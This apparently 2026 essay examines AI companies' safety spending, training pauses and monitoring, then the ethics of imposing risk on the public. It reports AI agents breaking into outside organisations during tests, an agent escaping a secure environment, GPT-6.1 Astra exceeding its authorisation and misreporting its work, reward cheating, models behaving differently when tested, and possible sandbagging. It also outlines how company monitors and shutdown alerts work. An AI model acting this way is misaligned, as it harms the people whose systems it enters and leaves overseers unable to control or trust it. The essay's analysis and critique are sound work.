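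OpenAI's 20% for monitoring can be converted to a share of the company's total computing. If monitoring covers a fraction *m* of the company's other computing work, it takes up 0.2 × *m* / (1 + 0.2 × *m*) of the total, which is about 5% if *m* is a quarter and 9% if it is a half. These shares are similar to the unconfirmed figure, but monitoring is only one part of safety work, and the match may be a coincidence.

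Training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took up about $6 billion of its computing costs in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical and 6% of that $6 billion went to safety, Anthropic spent roughly $360 million on safety computing in six months, or about 4% of all its computing costs and 2% of its revenue. Wages would add to this, perhaps a great deal.

Anthropic calls its figure conservative because, when computing power served safety and capability equally, it counted that power as capability work. It also points out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model. A researcher studying why a model deceives people may need months of thought and only a few chips, so a low percentage is compatible with a serious effort.

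The share also depends on what else the company is doing that week. Suppose it uses 6 out of 100 units of computing power for safety, then starts a training run that needs another 100 units. Safety's share falls to 3%, although the safety researchers still have their 6 units. Pausing training would raise the share without adding any safety work. Anthropic chose the sample week, which ended on the day OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own test. The figure therefore predates Anthropic's search of its own records, which found that Claude had hacked outside organisations.

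In Gan's race model, where companies start by devoting a similar share, 5%, to safety, raising that share reduced the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule on speed that applied to all the companies. Even a reliable figure for safety spending would not show how fast the rest of the company is moving.

Staff numbers have the same weakness. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company later moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and that by the end of November it was moving more than 100 others. Taking people off model training is a bigger sacrifice than hiring new ones, because it slows capability work directly. But outsiders can't calculate what share of the staff works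 on safety, because they don't know how many people already did or how long the newcomers will stay.

Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The problems could range from trivial to severe. The company's monitors screened more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. The low rate may mean that the agents mostly behave well, or that the monitors miss many decisions they should block.

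### Restraint before an accident

Restraint is better evidence of a company's own standards when it comes before an accident, because afterwards customers, politicians and courts demand it too. The best example of such early restraint is Anthropic's handling of Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability. The company announced a preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations. No law required this, and it came three months before the July break-in at Hugging Face.

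According to Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a four-month delay could have used up the whole lead. But the estimate is Amodei's own. Anthropic was also short of computing power in 2026, so it might have struggled to sell a demanding new model widely even without the delay. Limiting access did not fully protect the model either, as Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got into it on the day of the announcement.

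The government forced some of the year's other delays. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). These delays may have reduced the risk, but they don't show what either company would do without government intervention.

Anthropic's latest delay appears to have been voluntary. The company moved the start of its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. In the meantime it is working on alignment and on protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. It has set up restricted computing clusters and is replacing outside software with its own. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision, according to ABC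 News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That may be right, but the company had learned in July that its own models had broken into outside organisations, and it had political and public reasons to appear careful.

Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its prospectus of 26 October. In the risk factors, the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The decision came before the share sale, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic became patient only once it had the money, although it already expected to raise a great deal. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble, so even Tech Trenches believes that the company really did postpone something.

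Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic's warnings tend to arrive close to a product launch or a financing event. This is true but means little, because the company has so many of both. Between 22 September and 30 November it launched Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published its prospectus and listed its shares. Only five days in that period were more than eleven days from one of these events, so almost any announcement would have looked well timed.

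### Pauses after an accident

Most of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after problems. In August it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and have people attack them to find weaknesses. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, but continued with smaller runs to test its safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

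The Hugging Face break-in was one reason for OpenAI's slowdown, according to Constantin. The other was a set of test results on 7 August, after which OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Astra had no part in the break-in, so responding to its test results was a precaution. A week before OpenAI announced the slowdown, Senator Bernie Sanders had also demanded that the leading companies stop development. OpenAI's motives were probably mixed, since the danger had also become embarrassing, but its response could still have been sincere.

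OpenAI did not answer questions about when the slowdown began or when it expected to return to its usual pace. In September it wrote that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the worrying test results, with restrictions on the model's hacking abilities. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had rushed to finish the new safeguards.

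OpenAI's leaders have argued for a slower pace in general. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said no company should keep scaling up at maximum speed. He said this on the day OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day worked by a human, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026). Sam Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, as Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports. He also said that before a large reinforcement learning run, OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument for why the run is safe enough to start, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Earlier safety frameworks had concentrated on the release of finished models.

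In late September another agent escaped a secure environment during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and paused training of its most capable systems. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done.

OpenAI's decision to give up GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it will drop a planned product over the product's behaviour. The sacrifice was partly in the company's own interest, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. It may also have been brief, since by late November OpenAI was publishing data on GPT-6.2 and on a further internal model.

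Anthropic had said earlier in August that it did not need to slow down, but on 31 August it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic also tightened their monitoring. OpenAI's new tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and stop the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's system blocks an agent that appears to be escaping from a test and then calls a human. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

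Less is publicly known about restraint at the other large companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September. Companies sometimes restrict access for safety, but they also do it when they are short of computing power or still fixing a product, so a restriction is weak evidence of restraint unless the company explains the reason.

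### What kept moving

The pauses applied to certain kinds of training and to particular models, and sales continued. According to Tech Trenches, the products that would sell that quarter came out on schedule. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Sonnet 5.5 six days later. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its stock market debut. OpenAI released a new model on the same day as Opus 5.5, in the same week that it paused other training.

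That matters less if the danger lies mainly in future models, and Anthropic says its call for a slowdown was about those models. It is harder to tell whether the delays slowed capability research at all.

METR spent August to October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. It estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in thezvi. METR thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

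If Anthropic stopped all research for the six-week delay and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old pace. At METR's lowest estimate of 1.3 times the old speed, it would make about 60 weeks' progress, which is still more than a year's worth. The delay actually affects only one training run, while other research continues. It reduces the acceleration that the company's own tools are producing, but research still moves faster than it did in the past.

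The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, lost more than $600 billion on 14 and 15 September, as traders worried that slower AI development would mean less spending on chips. According to the Hindustan Times, shares recovered partly because Amodei and Altman stressed that their companies would not invest less. When Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, its shares rose by 15.9%. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise does not prove that investors welcomed the delay. It does suggest that they did not expect the delay to cost much.

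### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can partly check a decision to withhold a product, because they can see whether it is on sale. They could see, for example, that GPT-6.1 Astra did not appear on its planned date. A delay to training is much harder to verify. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to start the run.

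The same problem affects Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Safety research is exempt, so the company has to decide which projects count as safety. Some work serves both safety and capability, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably. In its measurement of computing power, Anthropic counted evenly balanced cases as capability work. If it counted them as safety research during the 14 days, the wait would restrict much less.

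Outside review helps, though the company still controls much of what reviewers can publish. METR reached its own conclusions about the speed of Anthropic's progress, but Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced those conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are believable, and the second would apply even to a company with no interest in profit, but readers still have to trust METR about evidence they cannot see.

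On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in thezvi, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic on employee-like access.

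Later in November OpenAI published a measure, perplexity, that could help outsiders follow its pace of development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen in training, so a lower figure means a better model. Pachocki proposed that companies use it to compare their models and agree on limits. He acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, so publishing it had a commercial cost.

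But perplexity covers only pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in thezvi, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, mainly because of what the company did after pretraining. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. It would also miss any risks from later training. OpenAI partly blamed the July break-in on rewards for cheating during that stage.

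## What AI companies owe the people they put at risk

Whether a company tested too little or released too soon depends on how much care it owed. The duty to take care has several independent grounds, so a reader who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense can reject one ground and still accept another.

### Risk without consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi that reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver asks his passenger, who is travelling with two close relatives, whether he should try to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. He concludes that Altman had the greater duty to hold back, because nobody knew the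 probability of disaster, eight billion lives were at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he would put at risk.

The comparison of stakes is the weakest of these points, because the possible benefits of AI are also far greater than five minutes saved. The lack of consent is harder to answer. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) starts from the claim that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others. A company that releases a dangerous model, or lets one escape from a test, exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. Unless something overrides their right, the company wrongs them even if no harm follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of throwing a brick from a high building without checking whether anyone is below. Most people would blame the thrower even if the street turned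 out to be empty.

Taken strictly, this right would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises each resident's chance of being killed, without asking permission. Steigleder makes the same point about modern technology in general in *Risk and Rights*. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with exempting very small risks. If stealing a penny violates someone's rights, as many defenders of rights believe, it is hard to see why rights should stop applying when the probability of harm falls below a certain level.

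Hansson replies that the right can be overridden if the risk belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, expose one another to similar risks, and all of them gain from being allowed to drive. People also trade different risks, as when someone lives beside a factory whose products she never buys and buys the products of a factory in another town. Hansson requires the system to be equitable because one that benefits everyone could still leave a lower class with most of the danger and hardly any of the benefit. He rejects the usual test in risk analysis, whether total benefits outweigh total risks, because it would let a company endanger one person to benefit another. He also rejects a rule that each risk must benefit the person exposed to it, since that would stop nearly all traffic.

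AI companies might meet this condition for some risks. A nurse whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted break-in may also benefit from AI in medicine, and a company can make the exchange fairer by taking precautions and compensating victims. But the exchange is lopsided, because ordinary people cannot expose an AI company to a comparable risk, as drivers do to each other. Compensation would also be impossible if a catastrophe killed everyone.

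Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, looks for a solution in the nature of risk instead of the nature of rights. He considers both how probable a harm is and how far events would have to depart from normal for it to happen. The distinction matters for the break-in at Hugging Face because, if training rewards agents for cheating, they can cheat without anything very unusual happening. That makes the risk harder to excuse than the risk of an equally improbable freak accident.

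Häggström accepts that individual consent cannot work for a technology that affects everyone. Giving each person a veto would amount to a ban, and without a veto, people have not given informed consent in the medical sense. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

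No institution could hold such a vote, and the makers of earlier technologies, such as cars and electricity, did not wait for one. A majority might also vote to endanger a minority. Häggström's standard is therefore a poor rule for deciding whether a company may release a particular product, but it does identify some conduct as wrong. Legislators cannot accept a danger on the public's behalf if a company has hidden it from them, and a user who accepts the terms of service does not agree for anyone else.

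### The care that any seller owes

Someone who dismisses every forecast of extinction can still hold an AI company to the same standard as a carmaker. In 1916 New York's highest court decided the case of Donald MacPherson, who was injured when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm, and it had no contract with MacPherson because it had sold the car through a dealer. The court still held Buick responsible, because a badly made car is dangerous, Buick knew that people other than the dealer would ride in it, and a reasonable inspection would have found the defect.

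Whatever the law requires, someone who sells a product that can do serious damage has a moral duty to take reasonable care to protect the people it may foreseeably hurt, whether or not they are customers. AI companies know from their own tests that their models can help people break into computer systems, so they owe this care to the people who rely on those systems.

In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, suggested deciding how much care is reasonable by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the earlier example, six more weeks of testing would cost the company $100 million and prevent an expected $200 million of damage, so releasing the model early would be careless by Hand's test.

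A defender of the companies can object that carmakers know what a sound wheel looks like, but nobody has a comparable standard for AI models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how to define acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harm. It also includes the question of how a company should weigh competing goals in a release decision when many of the effects are hard to measure. In addition, the direct cause of harm is often a criminal who misused the model.

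These difficulties do not remove the duty. A pharmacist who leaves the cabinet unlocked shares the blame for a theft he could have foreseen. If a company can't reliably measure a model's danger, it has reason to release the model to a few users first and watch the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how engineers tested airbags on dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women, and the airbags still caused a considerable number of mostly minor injuries. The engineers reduced those injuries by studying real accidents, and an AI company likewise has to keep taking care after it releases a model.

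Following industry practice is not always enough either. In 1932 Hand ruled against the owners of two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and most tug owners did not supply them. Hand wrote that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

### Foreseeing the danger and being able to prevent it

The leaders of AI companies have described the danger of their own products for years, whereas nobody showed that Buick knew the wheel was weak. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, according to Ethics Unwrapped, an education project at the University of Texas. Häggström notes that Altman also described the worst case that year as "lights out for all of us", and that Amodei put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

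Someone who foresees grave harm and goes ahead anyway is more responsible than someone who could not have known. Responsibility also grows with the power to prevent the harm. Before release, only the company can test a model thoroughly, decide who gets it and shut it down. Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the July break-in, while Hugging Face had no way of knowing that OpenAI was running the test.

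A company's duty depends on what it has good reason to know about a danger, including what it learns from its own tests and from other companies' accidents. It does not owe less because it stays silent or calls the danger imaginary. If the duty came from the public warning itself, honest companies would owe more than silent ones, and their lawyers might advise them to say nothing. A company that issues warnings its leaders do not believe is deceiving the public, which is a different problem.

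Governments are better placed than companies to set a common pace, since they can make rules for everyone. But they often learn about a danger from the company that created it, which gives that company a further responsibility to tell them in time to prevent harm.

Häggström compares the release of GPT-4 in 2023 with the first nuclear test in 1945. OpenAI judged in its technical report that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but said that fully understanding these risks required more research. Three physicists who had studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere also thought it very unlikely and called for more work. The parallel is imperfect because their report is dated 1946, the year after the test. Still, in both cases a small group judged a possible catastrophe improbable and went ahead on everyone else's behalf.

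Higher stakes justify demanding more evidence that something is safe. Hansson gives the example of someone who has carefully checked a revolver and says she knows it is empty, but who may still reasonably refuse to let another person point it at her head and pull the trigger. Häggström accordingly thinks that developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it, rather than critics having to prove it large. People who doubt the gravest risks, such as Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, may think that confidence is enough. If they are right about the risk, careful companies should find it easier to show that it is small, although nobody can prove that a complex system will never fail.

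### What managers may do when the law is silent

A manager might accept all this as a private citizen but object that shareholders did not hire her to protect strangers. Suppose no law forbids the early release in the example, which would impose $190 million of expected damage on other people.

The economist Milton Friedman (1970) held that an executive works for the owners and should run the business as they wish. That generally means making as much money as possible within the rules found in law and "ethical custom". According to *Book Reviews* in the Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal, both defenders and critics have misread this kind of theory as allowing managers to do anything profitable and legal.

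For Friedman, the manager's choice depends partly on custom. If decent businesses do not knowingly impose large losses on strangers for profit, she should wait. But frontier AI companies are creating their own customs, and could come to treat hurried testing as normal. Friedman also allows for owners who want something other than the highest profit, as some investors in a company with a public mission may. Owners who want profit, however, cannot authorise a manager to do what would be wrong for them to do themselves.

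Under stakeholder theory, managers must consider everyone their decisions affect, including staff, customers and neighbours. Boise State University's *Duties and Stakeholder Theory* points out that if ethics already requires this, most of the disagreement with Friedman disappears. The $190 million then counts against early release. But customers who want the model sooner are also stakeholders, as are employees with shares to sell. Without a rule for weighing these interests, a manager can justify almost any decision by choosing which to emphasise.

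The philosopher Joseph Heath gives a more definite answer. Society allows companies to pursue profit because, under the right conditions, competition makes them serve the public. A market failure, such as an externality, lets a company profit without serving the public. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* quotes his view that profiting from such failures is wrong because it "undermines the social benefits that justify the profit orientation". In the example, early release is profitable only because strangers bear most of the expected damage, so the company should wait even though no law requires it to. By the same reasoning, it should not exploit customers who cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one. However, if early release also brought the public more than $100 million in other benefits, the total gain would exceed the expected damage, and going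 ahead would be the efficient choice.

This shows a limit of Heath's approach, because a result can be efficient while some people suffer badly for the benefit of others. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) argues that the approach fails to rule out significant harms even when markets work perfectly, and that in real markets it demands either too much or too little. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, doubts that the approach applies to real markets at all. Economists have long known that when a market has several failures, correcting only one can make matters worse. For example, a company that gives up an unfair gain may lose the business to a more reckless rival.

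Heath's approach is still the most useful of the three for a manager with no law to follow, because it requires her to find out where the profit comes from. She also needs Hansson's concern for the individual, since a large public benefit does not by itself make a risk fair to the people who bear it.

### When the benefits might justify the risk

Delay can also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that AI far more capable than people could cure ageing and the diseases of old age. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation may kill him immediately, but he will die without it.

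Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live without such AI and 1,400 with it. The larger figure is the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the AI has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people's expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

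The choice changes if safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is often between zero and a few years. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the AI quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study.

Other calculations allow far less risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who acts for the whole of society and moderately dislikes risk would accept AI that raised economic growth to 30% a year only if the one-off chance of extinction was below 0.28%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the calculations value the benefits. Someone who already has a good life may gain less from vast extra wealth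 than from centuries of extra health, and may not want to risk that life for either.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases. Anthropic alone released four models between 22 September and the end of November 2026. The limit therefore has to cover every company's models together, and no single company can set it.

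Even Bostrom's argument allows plenty of ordinary safety investment. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 7.1 million people die in six weeks, or 0.09% of a world population of eight billion. If a six-week delay postponed a cure for all causes of death by just as long, it would still save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.09 percentage points. If the cure came only two or three days later, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate for a delay to one training run, the delay would need to lower the risk by less than 0.01 points.

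The comparison with surgery also leaves out who decides. A heart patient chooses for himself, but a company that launched such an AI would choose for everyone, including the young and healthy. Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. Bostrom does acknowledge that the old, the sick and the poor would gain more from an early launch than people who are well off. His analysis covers only people alive today, and he writes that it does not by itself imply any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic predicts that people will use the surgery comparison to argue for speed anyway.

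As those who favour speed can point out, nobody has asked dying patients whether they consent to a delay. So neither speed nor delay is neutral, which is a reason for the public to decide. AI companies are especially poor judges because they stand to profit. "A simple model of AGI deployment risk" also finds that it is rational for selfish decision-makers who value their own survival to accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity.

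Philosophers have tried to settle such questions by imagining what everyone would agree to without knowing their own place in society. John Rawls thought people would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest expected benefit. Rawls's rule suggests refusing even a fairly small risk of extinction, while Harsanyi's could accept a large one if the benefits were great enough. The imagined agreement depends on which rule one assumes, so a company cannot use it in place of a real decision by the public. Elected governments acting together would represent humanity imperfectly, but they have a better claim to decide than a company's board.

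### How others assigned blame at Boeing and Volkswagen

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when competition leads a company to cut corners. Boeing developed the aircraft to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It wanted airlines to be able to fly the new model without expensive retraining, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. Boeing also left a piece of flight-control software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after that software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor.

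A committee of the US House of Representatives blamed production pressure, poor design assumptions, concealment and weak regulation. Prosecutors took a much narrower view, charging that two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the aviation regulator about the software. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle the charge, with most of the money going to airlines and $500 million to a fund for the victims' families. The settlement stated that senior management had not facilitated the deception. The only employee prosecutors charged was one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had lost his job in December 2019.

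Volkswagen's engineers realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new US pollution limits and sell well. They wrote software that recognised emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only during them. The company put such software in about 11 million cars. It pleaded guilty in the US in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. US courts sent two employees to prison, and a German court convicted four former managers and engineers in 2025. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within days of the scandal and denied wrongdoing. A German court suspended his trial because of his health.

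Competition explained why both companies cut corners, but it did not excuse them. But the criminal cases focused on deception, and Boeing was charged with misleading a regulator, not with causing the deaths. An AI company that takes a reckless risk openly, in a field with few rules, might escape this kind of blame. The moral duty already applies to recklessness as well as lying, however far the law should go to close that gap.

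The prison sentences also went to people well below the top. Engineers who wrote or hid the software deserved blame, but senior managers choose the deadlines and sales targets that make it harder to be honest. At an AI company, people who set a release date before they know the test results share responsibility if the testing turns out to be inadequate.

Like Volkswagen's software, some AI models can detect when someone is testing them. Volkswagen's engineers intended their cars to cheat, but an AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, so its developer is less to blame at first. Once the developer knows this can happen, though, it can no longer offer good test results as sufficient evidence of safety.

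### What the duty requires

A company's first obligation is to test a model for serious dangers before exposing people to it. This also applies to use inside the company, since the July agents escaped during a test. Häggström points out that testers can never try every situation, and that a model might deliberately perform badly to hide what it can do. The company should therefore keep monitoring the model after release and say plainly which dangers its tests could not rule out. Rivals' behaviour does not remove this obligation, because a stranger endangered by one company still has a claim not to be endangered by another.

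The company must also disclose what people need to know to protect themselves. It should quickly warn anyone its models have harmed, and tell governments about dangerous capabilities and serious accidents. Competition can justify keeping a training method secret, but not hiding a danger. The company may withhold details that would help attackers, or help other companies build dangerous models faster, but it should then let independent assessors see them.

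AI companies also owe people security, regardless of what their rivals do. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, and a poorly isolated test can endanger people who have never used the company's products. Companies have a commercial reason to guard their models too, since competitors might copy them.

An AI company should let staff raise safety concerns with its board, regulators and independent assessors without losing their jobs or shares. This is a comparatively small burden, and competition does not make it necessary to silence them. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the company to halt production because he feared that exhausted workers were making mistakes. His warning showed that employees may see problems outsiders cannot, though it did not concern the software that caused the 737 MAX crashes. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees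 risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

A company must be willing to withhold a product, or shut one down, if it cannot reduce a serious danger to a level it can justify to the people exposed. Competition does not justify a release that would itself add an unacceptable risk. But if a model is already reasonably safe, and customers would use a much more dangerous competitor while the company spent another month making it safer, waiting could do more harm than good. This is a form of the replaceability argument, which companies can easily abuse, so a company that relies on it should have evidence that its rival's product is more dangerous and that customers would switch to it.

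How much a company spends on safety and how fast it moves can therefore depend partly on what other companies do. When rivals are careless, its last obligation, to support fair rules for the whole industry, becomes more important, because slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would, as in Gan's race model. A company may oppose a badly written bill, and it should not promote rules designed mainly to shut out smaller competitors. But if it says that competition prevents it from being as careful as it would like, it should support workable rules that would remove that pressure, even when they would reduce its profits.

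## Whether competition excuses a company from its duty

In 2015, Sam Altman argued that because people would build advanced AI anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. He was using a form of the replaceability argument, which is that an act does little harm if someone else would have done it anyway, perhaps worse. If the argument holds for AI, a company could build a dangerous model without leaving anyone worse off than if it had refused.

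### If I don't do it, someone else will

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such reasoning in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but he says, correctly, that another scientist will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that almost any wrongdoer could say the same, including a death camp guard whom a murderous regime could always replace.

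Glover judges acts mainly by their consequences, so he can't reject the argument just because the work is repugnant. He looks for consequences the scientist has left out. The scientist could spend those years on something useful, which the other applicants might never do. His colleagues may think better of weapons research if he joins it, and worse if he refuses on principle. If he takes the job planning to work slowly, he will have to deceive his employer for years and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life. Glover admits that these side effects don't always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, no other work and a large family to feed may do no harm overall by accepting.

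Bernard Williams published a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, opposes chemical weapons, but if he turns down a job making them, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Judged by results alone, George should accept the job, but Williams thought George's convictions gave him a strong reason to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams tried in much of his work to explain how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values.

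Glover replies that other people may be harmed if George puts his own integrity first. He discusses another of Williams's cases, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one himself. Glover would admire a man who couldn't bring himself to do it, though he would think the decision wrong. He has no sympathy for a man who lets nineteen people die to preserve his integrity. Williams's view is closer to Glover's than it seems. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, quotes Williams's remark that the utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, is "probably right" that Jim should shoot. Williams objected that utilitarians reach this answer too easily.

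MacAskill defends taking some morally controversial jobs. Suppose an engineer joins an oil company to give away much of her salary. If someone else would have taken the job, and she causes no more pollution than that person, nobody is worse off and the people she helps are better off. If her work changes who gets hurt, the harm must be an unintended side effect and the benefit must be much larger than the harm. MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

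These cases don't fit an AI company well. George keeps the other chemist out by taking the laboratory's only vacancy, but a company that joins the AI industry adds a competitor, because the industry has no fixed number of places. In Gan's race model, companies hurry more as their number grows. Schindler also did good partly by running his factories badly, but an AI company has to excel at work it considers dangerous, because it influences its rivals only if its models are good enough to worry them.

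A company might say instead that its own contribution to the danger is too small to matter. Kagan (2011) describes cases where the outcome is bad if enough people act, but no single person's act seems to affect it. Glover imagines 100 hungry bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the second, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

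He makes an exception for sharp thresholds, as in an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing. The danger from AI looks more like the beans example, because each poorly tested model adds some chance of an accident. A company is responsible for the risk it adds, even if its rivals add more.

Anthropic doesn't accept that a company may do something just because a rival would. It refused to lift its last limits on military use of Claude and lost a customer as a result, and OpenAI quickly made its own deal. On the strictest version of the replaceability argument, the refusal therefore achieved nothing. But it may have had side effects of the kind Glover describes, since some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court.

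### How one careful company might change the rest

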